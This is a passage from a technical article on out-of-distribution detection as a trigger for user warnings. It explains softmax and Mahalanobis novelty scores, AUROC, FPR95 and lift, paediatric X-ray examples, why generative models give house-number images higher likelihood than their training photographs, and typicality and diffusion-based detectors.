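# Out-of-distribution detection as a trigger for user warnings, and its limits

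## How a novelty detector becomes a warning, and what makes the warning useful

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs unlike a model's training data. A model's accuracy is usually tested on the same kind of examples it was trained on, but in use it also meets other kinds. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, will pick one even for a photograph that shows none of them, and will often assign it a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple way to catch such inputs, along with standard tests for it. Hundreds of papers have followed, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), whose *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark compares nearly 40 methods.

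An input is out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution, or familiar, if it comes from the same one. A novelty detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. A developer can use the flag to withhold the model's answer or to show the user a novelty warning, which is a message beside the answer.

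### From a child's X-ray to a decision

Suppose a hospital program has been trained on adults' chest X-rays to classify each image as healthy or abnormal, and a doctor gives it the X-ray of a three-year-old. The network turns this image, x, into a list of numbers called features and computes its answer from them. The detector reduces the same image to one number, the novelty score S(x), and the program raises a flag if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold.

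Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, built something close to this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*. They trained a network to tell healthy from abnormal chest X-rays, using a public collection that served as the adult reference. They then averaged the training features and scored each new image by its distance from that average. Using a threshold from industrial quality control, the detector flagged any image whose score was more than three standard deviations from the training mean. With children's X-rays as the unfamiliar inputs, it flagged 89.4% of them and passed 89.1% of the adult images.

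The other 10.9% of adult images drew false flags, meaning flags on familiar inputs. If the scores had followed a bell curve, only about 0.3% of familiar images would have landed outside three standard deviations, so a designer who took the false-flag rate from a statistics textbook would have been wrong by a factor of about forty. The choice of features matters even more. In another of the group's tasks, where the detector had to flag CT slices taken in the wrong plane, the same rule caught 98% of them with the features of one network and 1.4% with those of another. (The better network had seen labelled examples of the wrong planes in training, a luxury that real surprises do not offer.)

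A flag carries one bit of information. The developer chooses the words the doctor reads, perhaps "This image is unlike the assistant's training images." The doctor can't learn from this warning what is unusual about the image or whether the answer beside it is wrong. The doctor still has to choose between accepting the answer, reading the X-ray unaided and waking a paediatric radiologist.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

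The three-year-old's X-ray is a case of covariate shift, in which the input looks different but one of the model's labels is still correct. The chest is smaller and its proportions differ, but it is still either healthy or abnormal. Fog in front of a road camera and a new brand of scanner are also covariate shifts. Under new-class shift, which many papers call semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model was never taught, so every label it can give is wrong. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this in commercial software made for adults. A four-year-old had a malformation of the veins and lymph vessels in the chest wall. The software has no label for this and instead reported fluid around the lung and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter).

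Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found no consensus in the literature and argued that flagging such inputs works against machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. Zhang and colleagues accordingly count a blurry photograph of a dog as familiar. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks. They argue that because medical training data are scarce and robust generalisation is hard to reach, noticing a changed scanner may do more good than trying to be immune to it. Where the flag feeds a warning, the dispute comes down to whether the model errs more often on the shifted inputs, which can be measured.

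OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For the chest assistant, a chest X-ray showing an unlisted disease is near OOD, and a knee X-ray is far OOD. The line between near and far is partly a convention. On benchmarks of small photographs, Zhang and colleagues draw it by content, counting pictures of other objects as near and handwritten digits or textures as far. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, content gave no clear line, so they counted as near whatever existing detectors did poorly on. Near OOD is therefore harder on that benchmark by construction. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) think the word "near" is misleading because covariate shifts are even closer to the training data, and OOD research mostly leaves them out of its tests.

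### Two ways to compute the score

The score that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed needs nothing beyond the classifier's own output. The last layer of the network produces one number per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these. A low maximum suggests novelty, so the novelty score is the maximum's negative. With two classes and logits of 4 and 1, the maximum is about 95%. Logits of −6 and −9 give the same 95%, because only the difference between them matters. The score therefore measures how strongly the classifier favors one known class over the others, and an image that offers little evidence for any class can still get a high maximum. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average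 maximum probability of 91%. The method still worked tolerably, because real digits usually got an even higher maximum.

The second common score looks at the features instead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A new input with features f(x) then gets its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

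$$D(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix in the middle rescales each direction by its normal spread. With a single feature, D is the squared number of standard deviations from the average, so an image six units away scores 9 if the standard deviation is 2 and 36 if it is 1. A large D means novelty, even when the softmax gives one class a high probability. In one test, Lee and colleagues used a network trained on small photographs in 100 classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the distance detected 90.9% of unfamiliar scenes, compared with 45.6% for a refined softmax method.

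Neither quantity is novelty itself. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, observe that the softmax score reflects doubt about which known label fits, and the Mahalanobis score reflects whether the features are atypical; an unfamiliar input need not cause either. (Other detectors train a generative model and flag inputs to which it assigns a low likelihood, or probability density.)

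### What AUROC and FPR95 measure

Researchers mostly compare detectors by a number called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more novel than a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S_{\text{unfamiliar}} > S_{\text{familiar}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_{\text{unfamiliar}} = S_{\text{familiar}})$$

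Suppose three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, so the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

Mahalanobis detection can work very well on images from outside the chest. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) reports an average AUROC of 0.982 for it when attached to a chest X-ray classifier. Results are weaker on near OOD inputs. Across the three medical benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues, which cover tissue slides, keyhole surgery and brain scans, the Mahalanobis score averaged 0.79 on these inputs and maximum softmax probability averaged 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The Mahalanobis score also varied widely, from 0.63 on tissue slides to 0.96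 on brain scans. A detector can even fall below 0.5. A classifier of surgical instruments gave an average probability of 79% when it labelled a familiar image as a grasper, and 94% when it put that label on robotic instruments from operations on pigs. Detectors built on the classifier's output averaged an AUROC of 0.34 on those images, so they usually ranked the unfamiliar instruments as more familiar than the familiar ones.

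A warning system needs a threshold, and FPR95 measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that go unflagged when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through. In the same medical benchmarks, the average FPR95 on near OOD inputs was 51% for the Mahalanobis score and 92% for maximum softmax probability. Flagging 5% of all images at random would give 95%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this definition, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes that some studies instead set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and report the share of familiar ones flagged. An FPR95 of 10% means that the detector misses one unfamiliar input in ten under the first definition, but flags one familiar input in ten under the second.

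AUROC and FPR95 are calculated from the detector's scores and a record of which data set each input came from, so neither depends on whether the model's answer was right. If the hospital replaced its assistant with one that reads children's X-rays perfectly but kept the old detector, both numbers would stay the same, though every warning on a child's X-ray would now be pointless. Jaeger and colleagues describe this as testing against an "outlier" label when the stated purpose is to catch failures. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* and prefer to judge detectors by the model scope, the set of inputs that a particular model answers correctly.

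### Three conditions for a useful warning

A novelty warning helps doctors only if the detector flags unfamiliar inputs, the model is wrong more often on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and doctors make better decisions with the warning than without it. AUROC and FPR95 measure only the first of these conditions.

In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) ran adult-only software on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients up to 18 years old. It was right on 87.5% of them. Accuracy rose to 96.9%, close to the 97–99% that the vendor reports for adults, when the researchers excluded all children aged two or under and enlarged hearts, which doctors judge by different proportions in small children. The youngest children accounted for 81.5% of the errors that did not concern heart size, which implies that the software made such errors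 on roughly a quarter of their X-rays and about 3% of the rest. In one four-month-old girl, it mistook the normal thymus, a gland in the upper chest, for a lesion, with an abnormality score of 88%. A single radiologist who had seen the software's output provided the reference reading, which may have biased the comparison in the software's favour.

So unfamiliar inputs are riskier on average, but some carry almost no extra risk. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of the same product on 958 children and found worse results, with accuracy of 78% at ages two to six and 89.7% at seven to fourteen. Part of the problem was that the vendor had tuned the software's cut-off for reporting a finding to adults. Raising the cut-off from 15 to 44.5 increased overall accuracy from 83.4% to 89.8% without a novelty detector. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*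 (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of adult-trained imaging tools, and all but two reported worse performance in children.

### Lift

The first two conditions together determine how informative a warning is about error. Lift measures this as the error rate among warned inputs divided by the error rate among all inputs. A lift of 1 means that the warning gives the user no information about error.

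Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 inputs and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. The detector issues 100 warnings, and 20 of them are on inputs the assistant gets wrong. The error rate among warned inputs is therefore 20%, twice the overall rate, so the lift is 2. The other 80 warnings are needless, because the assistant answers those inputs correctly, whether or not they are familiar. The remaining 80 errors get no warning.

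Unlike AUROC, lift belongs to a detector in a particular place. Let u be the share of unfamiliar inputs, d the share of them that the detector flags, and f the false-flag rate; let a be the model's error rate on unfamiliar inputs and b its error rate on familiar ones. If within each group the flags fall on right and wrong answers alike, then

$$\text{Lift} = \frac{u\,d\,a + (1-u)\,f\,b}{u\,d + (1-u)\,f} \div \big(u\,a + (1-u)\,b\big)$$

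The lift is 1 if a equals b, no matter how good the detector is, or if d equals f, no matter how badly the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

The detector of Zamzmi and colleagues supplies realistic values for two of these quantities, about 89% for d and 11% for f. Add invented error rates of 25% on children and 5% on adults, and only the mix of patients is left to vary:

| Children per 1,000 X-rays | Warnings | Warnings on children | Error rate among warned | Error rate among all | Lift |
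|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 118 | 9 | 6.5% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 188 | 89 | 14.5% | 7.0% | 2.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 445 | 22.8% | 15.0% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 890 | 890 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 1.0 |

The detector, the assistant and the AUROC are the same in every row. In a hospital that rarely sees children, more than nine in ten warnings are false flags on adults, and an answer with a warning is barely riskier than any other. In a children's hospital, nearly every image triggers a warning, so the warnings don't help users tell bad answers from good ones. The lift is highest when the share of children is between these extremes. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

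The assumption behind the formula is probably too pessimistic here. Some of the children's X-rays in the test by Zamzmi and colleagues looked much like adult ones. These were presumably from older children, whose X-rays adult software reads well. If the flags are concentrated among the youngest patients, they are therefore also concentrated among the errors, and the true lift is higher than the table suggests.

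Even a respectable lift does not guarantee that the third condition is met. In the invented example with a lift of 2, the assistant is still right on 80 of the 100 warned inputs. A doctor who discards every warned answer and reads those images alone does better only if they get more than 80 right. The doctor also has little reason to relax when no warning appears, because the error rate among the 900 unwarned inputs is 8.9%, compared with 10% overall.

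## Generative models that find house numbers likelier than their own training photographs

The softmax and Mahalanobis scores both depend on a classifier, which can discard information that doesn't help distinguish its classes. A generative model instead learns the distribution of the inputs, so the obvious novelty score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the likelihood the model assigns to an input x.

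The simplest form of out-of-distribution detection is to fit a density model to the training inputs and refuse to predict wherever the density is too low, because the network has probably seen too few examples there. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed an early version of this idea for industry, where engineers found it hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs as an important source of errors and studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, using a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines as his test case.

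### A likelihood test with the wrong result

A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels is a point with 3,072 coordinates, and it takes a deep network to model the density of such data well. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's rule on networks of this kind in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Most of their experiments used Glow, a flow-based model. A flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers. Training adjusts f so that the training images get a high likelihood, which the change-of-variables formula gives exactly:

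$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term, the latent density, is the density of z under a fixed bell curve. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Without it, f could raise every likelihood by squeezing all images toward the peak of the bell curve.

Researchers usually convert the result to bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of coordinates. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. If likelihood worked as a novelty score, a model would need more bits for foreign images than for new images of the kind it was trained on. Glow needed fewer:

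| Glow trained on | Bits per dimension, own test images | Bits per dimension, foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The gap in the first row is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 coordinates, or about 3,300 bits per image. An average house number therefore gets a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of an average CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole histogram of house-number scores was shifted toward higher likelihoods, so the gap didn't come from a few odd images.

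PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, behaved the same way. A Glow trained on celebrity faces also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. The effect is not symmetric, because a Glow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model gave the highest likelihood to images of a single colour, for which it needed only 0.589 bits per dimension.

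Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, but the gap barely changed. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had higher likelihoods than the training photographs throughout.

### Same centre, smaller spread

House numbers had a slightly lower latent density than photographs, which is the right order, but their volume term was higher and outweighed the difference. To test whether the volume term was responsible, the researchers built a version of Glow in which it is the same for every image. This version still assigned house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs, and it was simple enough to analyse.

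The analysis compares the average log-likelihood of the foreign images, with distribution q, to that of the training images, with distribution p\*. Near the mean image x₀, a quadratic curve approximates log p(x). Averaging that curve over each distribution and subtracting removes the constant term. If both distributions have the mean x₀, the slope term vanishes as well, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

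Here ∇² log p is the curvature of the log density and each Σ is a covariance matrix. For the constant-volume Glow with a Gaussian latent density of variance σ², the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[\alpha_1^2(61.9-49.6)+\alpha_2^2(59.2-52.7)+\alpha_3^2(68.1-53.6)\right]$$

In each bracket, the first number is the variance of CIFAR-10 in one colour channel, summed over all pixel positions, and the second is the same quantity for SVHN. The α's depend on the network's weights but enter only as squares. Since SVHN has the smaller variance in every channel, the sum can't be negative whatever the weights are, which fits the failure of the ensemble. Switching to another latent density doesn't change the sign either, as long as the density is log-concave (its logarithm never curves upward).

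A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. Foreign data with mean 0 and variance 0.25 lie closer to the peak, so their average log density is higher than the training data's by (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375. Over 3,072 such independent coordinates, the difference would total 1,152 in natural-log units.

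Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and less variance. If this explains SVHN's higher likelihood, moving every pixel toward mid-grey should also raise the likelihood, because it shrinks the variance. They tested this on both data sets, and the likelihood rose. ImageNet, which varies more than either data set, also fits the explanation, since a Glow model trained on it gave both of them higher likelihoods than ImageNet's own test images.

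The derivation has limits. The researchers call the quadratic approximation crude, since it is accurate only near x₀. The means are only roughly equal, differing by up to almost 38 brightness levels out of 256 at individual coordinates. The result also applies only to constant-volume flows, so it doesn't prove anything about ordinary Glow, PixelCNN or VAEs, which fail in the same way.

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, objected that the mean and variance of each pixel reveal little about how pixels vary together. A small ball in the hole of a doughnut has the same centre as the doughnut and less spread in each dimension, but doesn't overlap it. The image sets don't seem to overlap much either. A network with three hidden units, given 30 numbers per image, correctly classified 99.1% of house numbers and 95.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Just and Ghosal then fitted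 a multivariate Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. Its likelihood separated the photographs from house numbers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

This is consistent with the general formula, which is exact for a Gaussian, but it shows how much the result depends on the curvature. For example, two neighbouring pixels might nearly always have nearly the same value in the training images, with a variance of 4 along the diagonal on which they rise and fall together and 0.01 along the diagonal on which they differ. Each pixel on its own then has a variance of about 2. In the foreign images the two pixels are independent, each with a variance of 1. A Gaussian that leaves out the correlation scores the foreign images 0.5 higher on average than the training images, because each pixel varies less. A Gaussian that includes it scores them 49 lower, because the two pixels differ far more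 than in the training images.

The simple Gaussian does not solve the problem for every dataset. When trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, it reached an AUROC of 0.865. In the same test, the most flexible flow that Just and Ghosal tried, with 44 million parameters, gave clothing the highest likelihood of any of their models, but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than guessing. A model that fits its training data better can therefore be worse at detecting out-of-distribution data.

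### Why the densest point is not a typical one

A sample from a high-dimensional distribution almost never lands where the density is highest. For example, a Gaussian with 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has its highest density at the centre. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √3072, or about 55, and rarely differs from that by more than 2 or 3. The density at the centre is about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at that distance, but the region near the centre has so much less volume than the shell at distance 55 that practically no sample falls there. If the centre stands for a uniformly grey image, that image has the highest density, but the model will almost never generate it.

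The region where samples fall is called the typical set. There, −log p(x) is close to its average over the distribution, which is the entropy. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suspected that house numbers lie outside the typical set of a CIFAR-10 model despite their high density. As evidence, they noted that Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number.

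Their typicality test takes a batch of M inputs and computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right|$$

where Ĥ is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. To set the threshold, the researchers drew many batches of the same size from familiar images kept out of training, and chose the value that 99% of those batches stayed below. Because of the absolute value, the test flags a batch whose likelihood is suspiciously high as well as one whose likelihood is too low. Bishop's rule flags only the second.

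This fixed the best-known failure, at least for batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and 100% of batches of ten, with about 1% false flags. When the training images were clothing and the test images were digits, it flagged 14% of pairs and every batch of ten. But a user deciding whether to trust one answer has only one input. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compares several methods, including a typicality score for single images, which has an AUROC of 0.714 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Averaging over a batch is better suited to checking whether a hospital's new scanner differs from the old one than to helping a doctor with a single scan.

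Larger batches don't help the test when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs have the same likelihoods. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs likelihoods so close to those of faces that the test rated the photographs as more typical than new faces. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged 1% of 25-image batches of letters, less than the 5% of clothing batches it flagged by mistake.

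Li and colleagues add that whether a point is "typical" depends on which property is measured. In the Gaussian example, a point at the centre is very atypical by its distance from the centre but typical by the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every sample. The typicality test avoids an explicit choice of property by using the density, but the density depends on how the data are represented, so the test still depends on the choice of representation.

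### Simple images are cheap to describe

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the house numbers with a standard identity. If inputs come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model p is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p(x)] = -D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) - H(Q)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the model, which is what a novelty detector should pick up. The second, the entropy of Q, measures how varied and unpredictable the inputs are and does not depend on the model. The first term lowers the likelihood of foreign inputs, but if they are much simpler than the training data, their lower entropy can raise it by more.

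In the one-number example above, the divergence lowers the average log-likelihood of the foreign data, which have variance 0.25, by 0.318, and their lower entropy raises it by 0.693, which gives the same net advantage of 0.375. The model in that example fits its training data perfectly, so poor training isn't always the cause.

The Glow results allow a rough version of this sum for real images. A Glow trained on house numbers encodes them at 2.057 bits per dimension, which can stand in for their entropy. The model trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389 bits for house numbers, about 0.33 more, because they are unlike its training data. It uses 3.464 bits for CIFAR-10 photographs, about 1.41 more than the house-number model uses for house numbers. The reduction from being simple is therefore over four times the increase from being unfamiliar. The effect isn't symmetric because photographs are both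 unfamiliar to a model of house numbers and more complicated than its training images. The same reasoning explains why a uniformly coloured image gets a higher likelihood than everything else.

Foreign inputs can have a higher average likelihood than familiar ones even if a detector ranks many individual images correctly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that when the gap is wide relative to its spread, a likelihood-based detector must misrank most pairs of foreign and familiar inputs. If a random foreign input's log-likelihood minus a random familiar input's has a positive mean μ and variance σ², then by Chebyshev's inequality the foreign input has the higher likelihood with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². When μ is five times σ, that probability is at least 96%, so the AUROC of the likelihood score is at most 0.04.

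If entropy causes the problem, one can try to cancel it with a likelihood ratio, log p(x) − log r(x), which compares the model p with a reference model r. Both terms contain the entropy of the incoming data, so it drops out on average. The reference can be a model trained on millions of miscellaneous images or an image compression program such as PNG, whose file sizes indicate how complex each picture is. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem think this cancellation may be why ratio methods have done well, and they trace the idea of such a ratio to Bishop's paper. However, they ran no experiments to measure how much of the failure is due to entropy.

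They also acknowledge a weakness in their account. If a model fitted the training data perfectly and no house number could ever occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, the divergence would be infinite and house numbers would have a likelihood of zero. Real models give house numbers a high likelihood, so poor fit is probably part of the explanation. Other researchers think it is the main cause. They argue that flows and convolutional networks learn how neighbouring pixels relate in almost any picture but learn too little about what the picture shows.

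### What the density leaves out

*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) points out that even a model without these flaws would assign densities that depend on the scale used to record the data. Suppose a brightness x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is flat, so no value looks more novel than another. If the same brightness is stored as y = x², the density of y is 1/(2√y), which is very high near 0 and lowest at 1. A detector with a density threshold would now flag the bright values, although the data hold the same information. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that such methods need prior knowledge about what should count as an anomaly.

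Li and colleagues make a related argument with Bayes' rule. What a detector should estimate is the chance that x came from somewhere else. The odds of that are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)} \times \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

where p(x) is the density of familiar inputs. Unlike the density, the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x) doesn't change when one stores the data differently. But a generative model of the training data supplies only its denominator, and in general that tells us nothing about the ratio.

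In their example, familiar inputs come from N(0,1) and unfamiliar ones from N(2,1), so the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is e^(2x−2). The familiar density is 0.004 at x = −3 and 0.054 at x = 2, so a low-density alarm flags −3 before 2. Yet the ratio is 0.0003 at −3 and 7.4 at 2, which means the odds that an input is unfamiliar are about 22,000 times lower at −3 than at 2.

Li and colleagues ask which model N(μ,1) would make the best detector. The correct model, with μ = 0, achieves an AUROC of about 0.86. As μ moves toward minus infinity, the model fits the familiar data very badly, but it ranks inputs from smallest to largest, and the AUROC rises to its maximum of about 0.92. This works only because the foreign inputs are known to lie on the right. If they came from N(−2,1), the badly fitting model would score 0.08 and the correct one still 0.86. The example shows that the best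 detector depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which can't be learned from the training data, and not that bad density models are better in general.

They found the same conflict with real data. The Mahalanobis score amounts to fitting a bell curve to the network's features for each class. When they replaced the fitted covariance step by step with an identity matrix, the fit to familiar ImageNet photographs got worse, but detection of unfamiliar ones steadily improved. Among flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, detection of CIFAR-10 photographs improved as the likelihoods on faces rose, then worsened beyond a certain point.

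A density model can also be right about details that don't matter. Li and colleagues imagine a collection of animal pictures with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that has learned the breeds correctly will treat any dog as far more novel than any cat. That is useless to someone who wants a warning about pictures of other animals. A model of the two categories would do better, but the developer has to know in advance which distinctions matter.

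Likelihood ratios look better on this view because the reference model stands in for the missing p(x | OOD). That model is in effect a guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like, so how well the method works depends on how good the guess is.

### Other signals from diffusion models

The newest detectors of this kind use a generative model without using its likelihood. Most use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. A detector can add noise to a new image, have the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. Using this reconstruction error assumes that the model restores familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones.

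Reconstruction error also fails on house numbers. Javid and colleagues used each of four image sets as the familiar one and tested it against the other three. When CIFAR-10 was familiar and house numbers were foreign, reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.148, so the model usually restored house numbers better than photographs. They split the gap in error into two parts. One is how much easier the foreign images are to clean, and the other is a penalty, never negative, for cleaning them with a model trained on something else. To measure the parts, they trained a second model on house numbers. The penalty offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage house numbers had from being easier to clean, so their simplicity outweighed their foreignness, as it does with likelihoods.

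The DUO detector adds a second signal. It nudges the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and records how strongly a middle layer of the network responds. Suppose the familiar images form two separate groups and a foreign image lies halfway between them. Enough noise hides which group an input came from, so the model restores the input to a point midway between the groups, and the foreign image comes out almost perfect. But the midpoint is also where a small nudge most easily shifts the result from one group toward the other, so the response is strong.

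| Familiar set, foreign set | Diffusion likelihood | Reconstruction error alone | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.545 | 0.148 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.601 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.524 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100, celebrity faces | 0.484 | 0.697 | 0.544 |
| Average of all 12 pairings | 0.584 | 0.704 | 0.897 |

EigenScore, the best earlier method in the comparison, had an average AUROC of 0.838. DUO handles the original house-number problem almost perfectly, and it takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics chip, compared with 9.48 seconds for EigenScore. This weakens any claim that generative models can't detect foreign inputs, because the network contains the necessary information even though the likelihood is a poor way to extract it.

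The last two pairings show that this success isn't uniform. A detector trained on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of 100 kinds of things, does little better than guessing on close-ups of celebrities, though a person would find these much easier to tell from CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-10 photographs. Earlier diffusion detectors were erratic too. DDPM-OOD, which is based on reconstruction, scored 0.944 on house numbers when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and 0.208 when ImageNet was. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the training loss of a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet worked fairly well as a score for detecting unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on close-ups of textures, which the model often restored accurately without having trained on them.

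DUO's designers chose which layer and noise levels to measure using only familiar images, with rotated and flipped copies standing in for foreign ones. When they replaced those copies with a real foreign data set of celebrity faces, the average score rose from 0.897 to 0.920, and the score for CIFAR-100 against celebrity faces rose from 0.544 to 0.769. The second gain overstates the benefit, because it was measured on the same data set they had used to choose the layer and noise levels. Still, the result is consistent with Li and colleagues' point that knowing something about the foreign inputs helps a lot.

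Plain likelihood does better in some fields outside photography. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on molecules bound to proteins, with entire protein families left out. In eight of nine data sets, its likelihoods correctly ranked the missing families by their similarity to the training proteins. The likelihoods also correlated with the errors of a separate program that predicts how strongly a molecule binds, which is the link between novelty and reliability that Bishop sought. But familiar and unfamiliar complexes still overlapped heavily, so a threshold on likelihood alone would not have separated them well.

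### A silent alarm

Suppose a photo-sorting program uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and shows a warning whenever Glow's likelihood for a photo is lower than for 95% of familiar photographs. If a user uploads a picture of a house number, the classifier has no correct label for it and labels it "truck" or "ship". No warning appears, because the picture has a higher likelihood than most real photographs of trucks and ships. A uniformly dark frame from a covered lens would be even less likely to trigger the warning. The warnings that do appear will tend to be for busy, detailed photographs of the kind the classifier was trained on.

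Such an alarm can be worse than none. Suppose 100 of 1,000 uploads are house numbers, and the classifier gets all of them wrong, along with 10% of the other 900. If the alarm flags 5% of the familiar photographs but only 1% of the house numbers, it issues 46 warnings, of which between five and six are on wrong answers. The error rate is therefore 12% among warned inputs and 19% overall, a lift of 0.63. A user who trusted the warnings would doubt answers that were more likely to be right than the unflagged ones. Nalisnick and colleagues advised caution with these models in "unprotected user-facing systems", though a user who looks at the picture can tell without a detector that a house number is not a truck or a ship.

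## Images from classes that resemble the training classes

A house number labelled "truck" is an easy mistake to spot. A mislabelled bird is harder to spot if its species is missing from the classifier's list. Every label the classifier can give is then wrong, but the list may contain a similar species, which the classifier will probably choose and which may look right. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, give unseen birds and vehicles as examples of near OOD inputs, and note that many detectors that do well on far OOD inputs struggle with near OOD ones.

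### The ImageNet test

OpenOOD v1.5 includes the standard large-scale test of this problem. Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes as familiar inputs and compare them with five sets of unfamiliar images, two of which count as "near" the training classes.

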